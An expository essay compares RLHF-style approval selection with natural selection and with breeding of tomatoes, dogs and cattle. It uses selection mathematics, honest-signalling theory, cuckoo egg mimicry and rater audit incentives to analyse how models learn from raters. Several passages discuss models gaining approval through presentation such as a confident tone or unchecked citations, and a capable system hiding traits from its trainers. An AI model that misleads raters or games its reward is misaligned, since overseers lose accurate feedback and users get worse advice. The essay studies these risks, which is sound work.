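# Selecting AI Behavior by How It Looks or by What It Causes

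## What natural selection and preference training each respond to

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common in a population when the organisms that carry it leave more offspring than the others do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models by having people compare a model's answers, then adjusting the model to produce the kind they preferred. Both repeatedly keep some variants and drop others, and neither needs anyone to write down in advance what a good result would be. Natural selection depends on whether organisms leave offspring, while an answer in RLHF scores well if someone who reads it likes it, usually before anyone has acted on it.

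### Natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ in build and behavior, some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Darwin illustrated this with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their pups inherit the long legs, and after enough generations most of the wolves have them.

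Biologists call an organism's success in surviving and reproducing its fitness. They use the word both for the number of offspring an organism actually had (realized fitness) and for the number it was likely to have, given its traits and surroundings (expected fitness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares expected fitness to fragility, since a glass can be fragile and never break, just as a well-built wolf can be disposed to have many pups but have none through bad luck. Only realized fitness affects the next generation, so luck adds noise. Over many wolves and generations, though, traits with higher expected fitness tend to spread.

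Natural selection acts directly on results, without an examiner judging which wolves have promising legs and letting those breed. A wolf with long, handsome legs and weak hips would go hungry, even though it would impress a judge.

Darwin drew this contrast between animal breeders and nature. "Man can act only on external and visible characters", he wrote in *On the Origin of Species*, whereas nature "cares nothing for appearances" except where an appearance is useful to the creature that has it. Appearance matters in nature when it has effects, as when a mate or a predator reacts to it.

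### Training on human preferences

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. Developers first train it on example conversations until it reliably answers questions, and then RLHF proceeds roughly like this:

1. The developer takes a prompt, for instance a question that a user once typed.
2. The model writes two or more different answers to it.
3. A rater reads the answers and picks the better one. The rater is a person, or another model standing in for a person.
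4. Once there are many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
5. The first model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many times.

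The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired 40 contractors to supply the human judgments. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts.

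The usual way to turn choices into scores is a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether the answer was true or what happened to the person who asked.

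The scores are therefore a proxy, a measured stand-in for what one cares about. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective" and points out that the chosen answer often isn't correct in absolute terms. Raters only preferred it to the other answers shown, which may all have been wrong. Lambert also notes that teams without the budget for human raters commonly use AI feedback instead, but the AI reads the answers at the same stage as a human rater would.

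It would be unfair to conclude that raters judge answers on charm. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT defined a harmless answer as one that should not cause physical, psychological or social harm, and they listed bad real-world advice among the things to mark down. Where two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, contractors had to ask which was more likely to harm an end user. The instructions named medical advice as a "high stakes domain", in which extra helpfulness could not make up for a lapse in truth or safety. So the contractors were supposed to care about consequences. What they could not do was observe them. They had the text, their own knowledge and a guess about what some stranger would do next. (While they were labeling the training data, as opposed to the final evaluations, the priorities ran the other way: Ouyang and colleagues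 had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.)

RLHF is now one of several stages in training a model. Another stage uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes without any rater by comparing the model's answer with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. The term dates from late 2024, and Lambert reports that the AI industry soon made this kind of training a priority.

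Preference training loosely resembles natural selection. The different answers to one prompt correspond to variation, the adjusted parameters carry the result forward as inheritance does, and the reward corresponds to differences in reproduction. The resemblance is limited, because in training an algorithm nudges one set of parameters in a calculated direction, whereas a population is many organisms that breed or die. This section compares only what reward and reproduction each depend on.

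### One answer, followed to its effects

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I've had headaches almost every day for months. Ibuprofen works, so I take it most days. Is that all right?" Taking painkillers on most days for months can cause headaches, which doctors call medication-overuse headache. Reply A is warm and brief, and tells the user to carry on with whatever works. Reply B explains that the pills may be part of the cause, advises seeing a doctor about cutting down, and warns that the headaches could get worse for the first week or two.

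Whichever reply the person gets, a chain of events begins. There is the text. The text changes what the reader believes about the pills. The belief leads to an action, such as taking one tonight or booking an appointment. The action has a result, in this case more pain or less this evening. And beyond the result lies the reader's later welfare, the state of their head and their health some months on. A developer could in principle take a training signal from any link in this chain. The place where the signal is read is the measurement point, and moving it can change which reply wins:

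| Measurement point | A signal one could read there | Reply it would probably favor |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A rater's choice on reading | A, unless the rater knows about overuse headache |
| Belief | A short quiz on the risks of daily painkillers | B |
| Action | Whether the reader followed the advice | A, since it asks for no change |
| Result | Pain reported the same evening | A |
| Later welfare | Days with a headache in the third month | B |

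Standard RLHF takes its signal from the top row. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is a problem. How useful an answer is to someone often depends on what they go on to do and how that turns out, rather than on the text itself. A rater who scores the text has to predict both, and the answer can influence the prediction. A rater who knows little about painkillers will learn about them mostly from the replies on the screen, so reply A is part of the evidence the rater uses to judge reply A.

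Approval selection is training or breeding that keeps whatever a judge likes on inspection. RLHF as described above is close to a pure case of it. Consequence selection keeps whatever actually produces a certain result, as with Darwin's wolves.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make much the same distinction in AI research in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They call the rater's verdict a "prejudgement" because the rater reaches it without seeing the action's consequences, and they contrast it with "grounded" rewards, which come from measuring what happened afterwards. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, whereas today an expert might simply read the advice and grade it. Their main objection to prejudgement is that it limits performance, since a model cannot learn a strategy that is better than its raters realize. An uninformed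 rater would undervalue reply B in this way. Approval selection can therefore discard good answers that look bad, as well as keep bad answers that look good.

The distinction between the two kinds of selection is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because a rater's approval is also a consequence of an answer. An answer causes a rater to click on it, and training reinforces answers that get clicks. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner applied that phrase to natural selection, learning in individual animals and the evolution of cultures, and said the process occurs "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". RLHF fits that description because it selects answers by one very early consequence, the rater's judgment.

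So it is better to think of these signals as lying on a scale. At one end, a judge reads the text before it has had any effect. At the other, only the outcome counts, not anyone's opinion of it. Many cases fall in between. Silver and Sutton allow that a grounded reward can come from a human being, such as a user who reports how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurts. That user is still giving a verdict, but someone who has eaten the cake knows how it tastes, while an expert reading the recipe has to guess. Where a signal falls on the scale depends on how much of the effect has already happened when someone judges it, and on how much the thing being judged can influence the judgment.

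Approval selection also has the advantage that a competent rater can reject a dangerous answer before it reaches anybody. To train a medical chatbot purely on outcomes, a developer would have to let people follow its bad advice and then measure the harm. Natural selection does work that way, and wolves starve in the process. A rater can also judge some qualities fully by reading the reply, such as whether it is polite or in the language the user asked for.

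### Why the difference matters for moral beliefs

The evolutionary debunking argument uses the origin of our moral values to challenge their justification. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it, because the pill was not truth-tracking: it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. The argument's causal premise is that natural selection did much to shape our moral values, and its epistemic premise is that natural selection, like the pill, does not track the truth about them. It concludes that our moral values are unjustified, which is weaker than saying they are false.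 Sharon Street's version adds that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce, so our values would be very unlikely to match the truth. Dale and Saad call the argument extremely controversial, and some critics reject it because they think it would also debunk too many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality.

A language model that answers moral questions also has a causal history, which includes RLHF. Raters preferred some moral statements to others, and training made the model produce more of the kind they preferred. Whether a debunking argument applies to those statements, and how strong it would be, depends on what that training responded to. One open question is whether, and under what conditions, choosing by appearance favors answers that merely seem good over answers that are good. Another is whether rewards from tests and real outcomes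 change that or only move the problem to a later step.

Selection by consequences favors whatever produces the selected consequence, whether or not that consequence is good. In natural selection, what spreads isn't always good even for the organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions genes that spread through a population without helping the organisms that carry them reproduce, because they are copied into more than their share of the offspring. Outcomes chosen as rewards for AI systems may not be good either. A chatbot rewarded only for relieving a user's headache by the same evening would learn to recommend a pill, whatever its later effects. Silver and Sutton's list of real-world signals that could serve as rewards includes health metrics and exam results, but also profit, sales and likes.

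## Breeding by appearance and breeding by performance

AI training resembles selective breeding more than evolution in the wild, because a developer, like a breeder, decides what to reward and which variants to copy. The comparison is useful because breeders have selected both by eye and by measured performance, and geneticists have recorded the results.

Boudry and Friederich defend the comparison in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that competition between AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and so will tend to produce selfish, power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same conditions but has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders stopped the aggressive ones from reproducing. They think the result depends on who controls reproduction. Biologists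 usually call a population domesticated if humans decide which animals breed, and current AI systems fit this definition, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. If AI systems ever did copy themselves without supervision, Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's worry. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs.

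Training is much more precise than breeding, which limits the comparison. A breeder has to wait for chance to produce a better puppy and then take or leave the whole animal, whereas training makes small, calculated adjustments. Developers also choose the text a model is trained on before any rating starts. This precision is useful, but it does harm if the signal is bad.

Dogs also don't know what the breeder is looking for, whereas a capable AI system might work it out and hide whatever would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system needs selfish aims before it has a reason to hide them, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks but less reassuring about approval selection, where an answer can mislead a rater without any motive behind it. In the headache example, the warmth and brevity of the reply about painkillers would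 be enough to mislead the rater.

### Tomatoes, dogs and cows

For about 70 years, tomato breeders favored plants whose unripe fruit is an even light green, without the dark "shoulders" that older varieties have around the stem. Even fruit ripens evenly, and growers can tell more easily when to pick it. In 2012 Ann Powell and colleagues traced the trait to one gene, in a paper that Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes* reprints with notes. The gene makes a protein that builds chloroplasts, the parts of a cell that carry out photosynthesis, in the fruit. All the pale varieties they examined carry one extra letter of DNA, which cuts the protein from 310 building blocks to 80 and disables it. An unripe tomato makes up to a fifth of its own food by photosynthesis, so this matters for taste. Ripe fruit with the working gene contained 10% more soluble solids, which are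 mostly sugars. (The paper also contains a figure of 40% more sugar, but that comes from plants engineered to make extra protein of this kind.)

Ezura and Park (2026) tested the explanation by repairing the gene in *Reactivation of a loss-of-function SlGLK2 allele*. They deleted 13 DNA letters near the fault, which made the rest of the gene readable again. The green shoulders came back, soluble solids rose from 6.3 to 7.4 on the Brix scale (about 17%), and the fruit stayed the same size. They took only four measurements per group, in a variety used as a laboratory model, so the exact percentage may not apply to commercial tomatoes, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Breeders who selected by color also bred out some of the sugar, and they had no way of seeing this.

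Breeding dogs for looks seems to have let their behavior drift. Breeders of German Shepherds first selected for work and temperament in the late 19th century, but by 1909 the breed was splitting into working dogs and show dogs. Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*, grouped 373 Swedish dogs by their DNA alone and found two clusters. One, with 222 dogs, contained all the police dogs, and the other, with 132, contained all the Swedish show champions. The remaining 19 fell in between. In a standard behavior test, the working dogs were more playful, more curious, more eager to chase and friendlier to strangers, but not more aggressive. The stretch of DNA where the clusters differed most contains genes for coat color. *Genomic data illuminates demography, genetic structure and selection* describes a similar split among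 British Labradors, with some of the differences at genes that affect head shape.

Fadel, Driscoll and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trait Impulsivity Indicate Diversification of Dog Breeds*, asked the owners of 1,161 Border Collies and Labradors about their dogs' impulsivity. Working Collies differed from working Labradors on three of the four scores, but show Collies differed from show Labradors on only one. This is consistent with show breeders having stopped maintaining the temperament that each job required. However, the effects were small, and the sample had 656 working dogs but only 193 show dogs, which made breed differences harder to detect among the show dogs. *Prioritization of Appearance over Health and Temperament Is Detrimental to the Welfare* also points out that dogs from working lines can be badly suited to life as pets, so show dogs are not simply worse dogs.

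Dairy cattle are the best-documented case. Farmers long judged cows by their build, or conformation, on the theory that a productive cow looks productive. Miglior, Fleming and colleagues (2017) trace the research on this theory in *A 100-Year Review*. In 1920, Gowen confirmed that build and milk production were related, but concluded that build was a poor guide. Later researchers put the correlation between conformation and milk fat at 0.19 within a herd, and the genetic correlation at 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Conformation Traits and Milk Production Traits* cites a genetic correlation of 0.06 between a cow's overall score and its milk yield. The judges also weren't very consistent, with a repeatability of 0.34 to 0.55. Looks were not worthless, though, since one judged trait, "dairy character", had a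 genetic correlation of at least 0.95 with milk in a 1960 study.

The alternative was to select cattle by measured milk yield, which meant judging a bull by his daughters. Weigel and colleagues (2017), in a companion review, date the first serious attempts to about 1915, when bull associations began comparing daughters' yields with their mothers'. These comparisons achieved very little for decades, because most bulls had only a few daughters and a well-run farm could make a mediocre bull look good. Artificial insemination then gave the best bulls hundreds or thousands of daughters in many herds, and from the 1950s statisticians compared each daughter with other cows in the same herd. By the 1970s, genetic gains were adding about 45 kg of milk per cow per lactation each year. American cows now give four times as much milk as in 1945, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact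 on U.S. Dairy*, although part of the increase comes from better herd management.

Selecting on results also caused problems. Genes that raise milk yield tend to reduce fertility and make udder infections more likely. Miglior and colleagues report that breeders selected for production alone from the 1930s to the 1970s, and broadened their goals mainly after recognizing that other important traits had declined.

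Some evidence also favors judging by eye. Holstein Association USA, which represents the breed, reports that in records of over a million cows, the best-scored quarter produced 13,389 pounds more milk over their lifetimes than the worst-scored quarter. Part of the difference arose because the best-scored cows stayed in the herd longer. Well-built cows may stay healthier, in which case conformation is a better guide to how long a cow will last than to its daily yield. But farmers choose which cows to keep, and they may keep the ones whose looks they like. Preferences for appearance can persist even where breeders have good records. *Selection on milk production and conformation traits during the last two decades* found that in Japan between 1993 and 2012, conformation had a weight of 27% in the genetic gains breeders intended and 44% in the gains they made.

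### How selecting for one trait changes another

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 covers all of these cases:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_j, z_j)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_j \, \Delta z_j)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $j$ labels an individual, such as a tomato plant. $z_j$ is its value on some trait, such as sugar content, and $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. $w_j$ is the number of offspring the individual leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number. $\Delta z_j$ is the average value among the individual's offspring minus its own value, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all individuals. $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of one thing tend to have more of the other, and negative if they tend to have less.

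The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term corrects for offspring that differ from their parents. If a breeder keeps some plants, discards the rest and lets the kept ones reproduce equally, the covariance term is the trait's average among the kept plants minus its average among all the plants. The breeder's aim isn't part of this calculation, so sugar falls if the plants chosen for their color happen to have less of it.

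To predict how large such a side effect will be, breeders use the formula for correlated response:

$$CR_Q = i \, h_A \, h_Q \, r_G \, \sigma_Q$$

Here $A$ is the trait the breeder selects on, $Q$ is another trait, and $CR_Q$ is the change in the average of $Q$ in one generation. The selection intensity $i$ is the difference between the average $A$ of the kept animals and that of all animals, in standard deviations of $A$. Keeping the top half gives $i = 0.80$, and keeping the top 10% gives $i = 1.755$. $h_A$ and $h_Q$ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, where heritability is the share of a trait's variation that selection can pass on to offspring. $r_G$ is the genetic correlation between the traits, and $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of $Q$.

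Selecting on $Q$ directly would change it by $i \, h_Q^2 \, \sigma_Q$. Selecting on $A$ changes $Q$ by a fraction $r_G h_A / h_Q$ of that amount. So if conformation and milk fat are about equally heritable, a genetic correlation of 0.18 means that a farmer who selects cows by their looks improves milk fat about 18% as much as one who selects equally strictly on milk fat itself.

### From breeding to training

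This mathematics carries over to AI training fairly well. Biologists describe how competing types spread through a population with the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_k = x_k (f_k - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of the population in type $k$, $\dot{x}_k$ is how fast that share changes, $f_k$ is the type's fitness, and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below.

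RLHF commonly uses a policy-gradient method, which makes an answer more likely if it earned more reward than average. Take the simplest possible model, which has a separate adjustable number $\theta_k$ for each answer $k$ and gives that answer with a probability $\pi_k$ proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$. If $J$ is the average reward the model earns, $r_k$ the reward for answer $k$ and $\bar{r}$ the average reward over the model's answers, the update follows

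$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = \pi_k (r_k - \bar{r})$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness. The two processes aren't quite identical, because this update changes the probabilities only indirectly, through the numbers $\theta_k$. A variant called the natural policy gradient reproduces the replicator equation exactly in this simple case. A real language model also uses the same parameters for all of its answers, so rewarding one answer changes others, much as selecting cattle for one trait changes genetically correlated traits. If raters reward a confident tone in cooking advice, the model may also use that tone in medical advice.

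Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, applies the replicator equation to RLHF as a game between two models, each of which can behave well or badly. Mattsson assumes the equation because it resembles gradient descent, rather than deriving it from a training update. When only one model behaves well, the judge rewards that one, with a small error rate. If the judge favors neither model when both behave alike, training settles with both behaving well. But if the judge strongly prefers one model in those cases, Mattsson concludes that the other ends up behaving badly.

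The payoffs as Mattsson prints them don't quite lead to that conclusion. Suppose the judge picks the better-behaved model 90% of the time when there is one, and the favorite takes 95% of the reward when the models behave alike. Then one model always gains by switching its behavior, so the two never settle. But they cycle around a mixture in which the favorite behaves well about 94% of the time and the other model about 6%, so Mattsson's conclusion is roughly right on average. The judge's bias when the models behave alike is enough to spoil the training, even though it is usually right when one behaves better.

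### A worked example

Suppose a developer has thousands of slightly different versions of a medical chatbot and wants to keep the best 10%. Each version has a quality $Q$, which is how much its advice really helps people. It also has a presentation $P$, which covers everything that raises its ratings without helping anybody, such as charm or an air of certainty. Raters can't separate the two, and their rating is the sum:

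$$A = Q + P$$

Let $Q$ and $P$ be independent, with variances of 1 and 1.78. The variance of $A$ is then 2.78 and its standard deviation is 1.667. The correlation between rating and quality is $1/1.667 = 0.6$, which is much higher than the correlation between cattle judges' ratings and milk fat.

The example assumes that $Q$ and $P$ follow bell curves and that the developer selects only once. It also assumes full heritability, meaning that copies of a version are exactly as good as the original, which is unrealistic for cows but reasonable for software. With both heritabilities equal to 1, the correlated response reduces to the selection intensity times the correlation times the standard deviation of quality.

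Keeping the 10% of versions with the highest ratings raises the average rating by $1.755 \times 1.667 = 2.93$. Quality rises by $1.755 \times 0.6 = 1.05$ standard deviations, which accounts for only 36% of the increase in ratings. The remaining 1.87 comes from presentation. Approval selection still improves quality substantially, since the average version kept is better than about 85% of the versions the developer started with.

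Now suppose the developer ignores ratings, gives each version to one patient, and counts that patient's headaches three months later. Patients differ for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so assume a single outcome correlates only 0.4 with quality. Selecting on it raises quality by $1.755 \times 0.4 = 0.70$, less than selecting on ratings did.

A single outcome correlates 0.4 with quality, so luck has a variance of 5.25. If the patients' luck is independent, averaging the outcomes of ten patients per version cuts this variance to 0.525. The average then correlates $1/\sqrt{1.525} = 0.81$ with quality, and the gain is 1.42.

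| What the developer selects on | Correlation with quality | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's outcome | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Raters' judgment | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Average of three outcomes | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| Average of ten outcomes | 0.81 | 1.42 |
| Quality itself | 1.00 | 1.755 |

Real outcomes are therefore not automatically a better signal than opinions. In this example, matching the raters takes three patients per version, so a developer who can test each version on only one patient should use ratings.

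### Luck and shared bias

Weigel and colleagues note that bulls with few daughters were more likely to get extremely high or low ratings, so an early cattle breeder who picked from the top of the list would often have bought a bull that had been lucky. Later methods moved each bull's rating toward the average, with larger adjustments for bulls with fewer daughters. In the chatbot example, when each version is tested with one patient, the top-scoring versions look 4.39 points better than average, but only 16% of that advantage is real.

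Natural selection likewise needs many wolves for good and bad luck to cancel. In a small population a useful gene can disappear by chance.

Asking more raters does not remove presentation in the same way. If every rater likes an air of certainty, ten raters will overrate a confident chatbot by as much as one does. Suppose instead that half of the variance in $P$ comes from individual raters' quirks and half from tastes they all share. Averaging ten raters then raises the gain in quality from 1.05 to 1.25, but no number of raters can raise it above 1.28. A reward model that learns from tens of thousands of comparisons can likewise average away the quirks of particular contractors, but not what they have in common, including their shared mistakes.

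Outcomes can share a bias too. Judging versions by the pain patients report the same evening favors the one that recommends another pill, and asking a thousand patients instead of ten would only make that result more certain. Cattle breeders had a similar problem when a bull's daughters all lived on one good farm. They needed to see daughters in other herds and compare them with the cows around them, because adding more daughters on the same farm wouldn't have removed the bias.

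### When quality falls

In the worked example quality rises even though most of the improvement in ratings is fake. For quality to fall, the versions with higher ratings have to be worse on average. The covariance between rating and quality is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, Q) = \mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Cov}(Q, P)$$

and it is negative only if $\mathrm{Cov}(Q, P)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(Q)$. Put less formally, a version that gives up one point of quality must typically gain more than one point of presentation. A mild trade-off between substance and polish isn't enough. With the variances above, the correlation between $Q$ and $P$ would have to be below −0.75. If it were −0.9, keeping the top 10% would raise the average rating by 1.08 and lower quality by 0.57.

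Repeated selection creates such a trade-off by itself to some extent. A version with mediocre advice can reach the top 10% only by being very polished, so quality and polish are negatively related among the versions that survive. In the example, the correlation between rating and quality drops from 0.60 to 0.29 among these versions. Because the correlation stays positive, a second round of selection would still improve quality, but more slowly. For quality to decline, polish would have to reduce substance for some other reason. In tomatoes, that reason was a single gene that affected both color and sugar.

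*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explored the same question with simulated models. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world. The simulation copied models with higher scores more often. When score and value were uncorrelated, the average true value ended at −0.03, and when they were perfectly correlated, it ended at 0.40. The average test score ended at about 0.4 in both cases, so someone who saw only the scores could not have distinguished them. Stricter selection had little effect on the final populations.

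Eicher then added a trade-off by drawing beliefs from three groups: beneficial ones with high scores, roughly neutral ones with low scores, and harmful ones with scores as high as the beneficial ones. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from the harmful group, about 32% of the final beliefs were harmful but high-scoring, though some of these may have come from the neutral group. When the three groups were equally common, the average true value ended at about zero. These results follow largely from the numbers Eicher chose, and how often real answers resemble the harmful group is an empirical question. Real answers can involve such a trade-off. The second headache reply, for example, is more useful but less pleasant to read because it warns that cutting down on painkillers may hurt for a week or two. If most of what makes advice good also made it less pleasant to read, and readers disliked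 it enough, the best-rated advice would be worse than average.

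## Signals and reputations in nature

Natural selection also works through appearances. A peacock's chance of having offspring depends on whether peahens like how he looks, and a harmless insect can survive because a bird mistakes it for a wasp. Animals choose mates, food and eggs by what they can perceive, and their choices affect which other organisms reproduce, so approval selection is common in nature. It differs most from RLHF in what happens to a judge who chooses badly.

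### Mate choice

In an experiment published in 1982, the biologist Malte Andersson cut the long tail feathers of some male widowbirds in Kenya and glued the pieces onto others. Males with artificially long tails attracted more nesting females than males with normal or shortened ones. Lengthening the tails hadn't made the males healthier or better fathers, so the females were responding to the tail itself, much as a rater might respond to an answer that sounds certain.

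Ronald Fisher had explained decades earlier how such a taste can sustain itself. A female who prefers long tails tends to have long-tailed sons, and daughters who share her preference. If most females already like long tails, her sons will find mates easily and give her many grandchildren, even if the tail has no other use and makes them easier for predators to catch. Tails then lengthen until the losses to predators cancel the gain in mates. Here approval and reproductive success go together, because a male needs females' approval to have offspring.

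The alternative explanation is that a long tail is evidence of something useful, because a sick or starving male couldn't grow or carry one. Biologists still argue about how much of mate choice each explanation accounts for. The second explanation also has to account for why weak males don't fake the evidence.

### Why some signals stay honest

Biologists call a trait or an act a signal if it evolved because of its effect on whoever perceives it. *Cooperating to show that you care* gives the standard condition for an honest one: signaling has to be worth its cost for honest signalers but not for dishonest ones. If $b$ is the benefit of being believed and $c$ is the cost of the signal, then

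$$b_{\text{honest}} > c_{\text{honest}} \quad \text{and} \quad b_{\text{dishonest}} < c_{\text{dishonest}}$$

A signal can be riskier for some animals than for others, as when animals pick fights to show their strength. A good fighter is less likely to get hurt than a weak one. The benefits can also differ. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one does, so loud begging may be worth the effort only to the hungry chick.

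Suppose begging uses 2 units of energy, and a meal is worth 5 units to a hungry chick and 1 unit to a full one. The hungry chick gains 3 units by begging and the full one loses 1, so a parent who feeds whichever chick begs will feed the hungry one. If begging used only half a unit, the full chick would beg too, and the parent couldn't tell from the begging which one was hungry. But using more energy doesn't always make begging a reliable signal, because neither chick would beg if it took 6 units.

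Other signals stay honest because they are physically hard to fake. A red deer stag with a longer vocal tract has a deeper roar, so a small stag can't easily sound like a big one.

Many features that please a rater fail this test. A language model needs about as many words to sound confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and a rater who can't tell the difference will approve of both equally. Confidence may still be informative at first, since people who write confidently often know their subject and models learn from their writing. But if training rewards a confident tone regardless of accuracy, the tone will stop being evidence of accuracy. A citation is harder to fake, because a false claim seldom has a real source behind it, but it only helps if the rater looks it up, since an invented citation earns the same approval when nobody checks.

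### Cuckoo eggs

In mimicry, one organism benefits because others mistake it, or something it makes, for something else. Hoverflies with wasp stripes can't sting, but the stripes give them some protection from birds. This works best while the mimics are rare, since birds that kept finding striped insects harmless would stop avoiding them.

Cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests, and hosts that don't notice raise the cuckoo's chick. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied the African cuckoo and its host, the fork-tailed drongo, in southern Zambia, and found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests. The true rate is probably higher, because drongos may have thrown out some cuckoo eggs before anyone inspected the nest.

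The imitation is very good. According to a model of bird vision, a drongo couldn't tell the average cuckoo egg from the average drongo egg by color. A statistical classifier that used measurements of color and pattern assigned 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs to the right species, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers occasionally failed to notice a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

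Drongos nevertheless seem to detect nearly all cuckoo eggs. Each female drongo lays one type of egg throughout her life, but the types range from white to reddish brown and from plain to speckled or blotched. Biologists call this individual pattern a signature. Cuckoo eggs vary over the same range, but a cuckoo's egg usually doesn't match the drongo eggs in the nest where she lays it.

Lund and colleagues tested the drongos' judgment by swapping one egg in a nest for another drongo's egg and watching for up to four days. The team usually chose a similar-looking egg to make the task hard. The drongos rejected the foreign egg in 76 of 114 trials. The researchers then built a model that predicts rejection from the difference in pattern between two eggs, and applied it to 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs. It predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. If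 every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, it would predict only 35.9%.

The percentages are rough, because the simulation used only 28 cuckoo eggs and differences in pattern explained only about 30% of the variation in how drongos responded. The gap between the two figures is still too large to be explained by this imprecision. It also severely limits the cuckoos' reproduction. Lund and colleagues estimate that a female who lays 20 eggs a year has 1.26 of them accepted and, since only about a fifth of drongo nests survive, produces about one surviving chick every four years.

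A reward model is in some ways like the imaginary population of identical drongos. The same model scores every answer in training, so a trick that works once will work again, and the training algorithm makes successful tricks more common. Copying the drongos' defense by using many reward models that score answers differently would probably help a bit. But a drongo can also compare a suspicious egg with eggs that really are hers. Raters often have nothing reliable to compare a reply with, for example when they don't know the right answer to a medical question.

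### Who pays for a mistake

A drongo that hatches a cuckoo typically loses her own brood. If drongos never rejected eggs, they would lose at least 17% of their nests this way. Rejecting 93.7% of cuckoo eggs cuts this to about 1%, though they still lose the egg that the cuckoo removes when she lays. Being too suspicious also harms drongos. In 6 of the 114 trials, they threw out one of their own eggs, either instead of the foreign egg or along with it. Drongos that make either mistake more often leave fewer offspring, so natural selection acts on how drongos judge eggs as well as on the eggs themselves.

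A paid rater loses nothing by approving a misleading answer, because the harm falls on a later user whom the rater will never meet. A rater who approves the reply telling a headache patient to keep taking ibuprofen every day earns the same fee even though the patient gets more headaches. Many raters are no doubt conscientious, but nothing in the basic setup makes careful raters more common than careless ones.

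Audits can change this. Suppose checking a pair of answers properly costs a rater $k$ in time, and without checking the rater would pick the worse answer with probability $p$. The developer audits a share $a$ of the judgments, and the rater loses $L$ whenever an audit finds a mistake. If checking always reveals the better answer, it pays when

$$p \, a \, L > k$$

Suppose checking takes ten minutes, which the rater values at \$4, and $p$ is 0.2. If the developer audits one judgment in twenty, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds \$400. Auditing half of all judgments lowers this threshold to \$40, which is still a lot to lose over a single comparison. For the drongo, $a$ is effectively 1, because she loses the brood if a cuckoo hatches, whether or not anyone inspects the nest.

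An audit also needs an auditor who can judge the answers better than the raters can. If the developer checks each rater's judgment against that of a second person who has read the same two answers, raters do best by guessing which answer that person will prefer. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly by how often their judgments agreed with those of its own researchers. This screens out careless raters but doesn't catch the researchers' own mistakes.

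Tracking raters' reputations gives them something to lose across many judgments, because careful work today leads to better-paid work later. To do this, the developer needs at least some questions with known answers to mix in with the others. Under expert review, a specialist has no more to lose than any other rater, but a headache specialist would recognize medication-overuse headache and immediately reject the first reply. Expertise may matter more than stakes when experts know the answer and take the time to read properly, but experts who don't know the answer must also judge it by how it looks.

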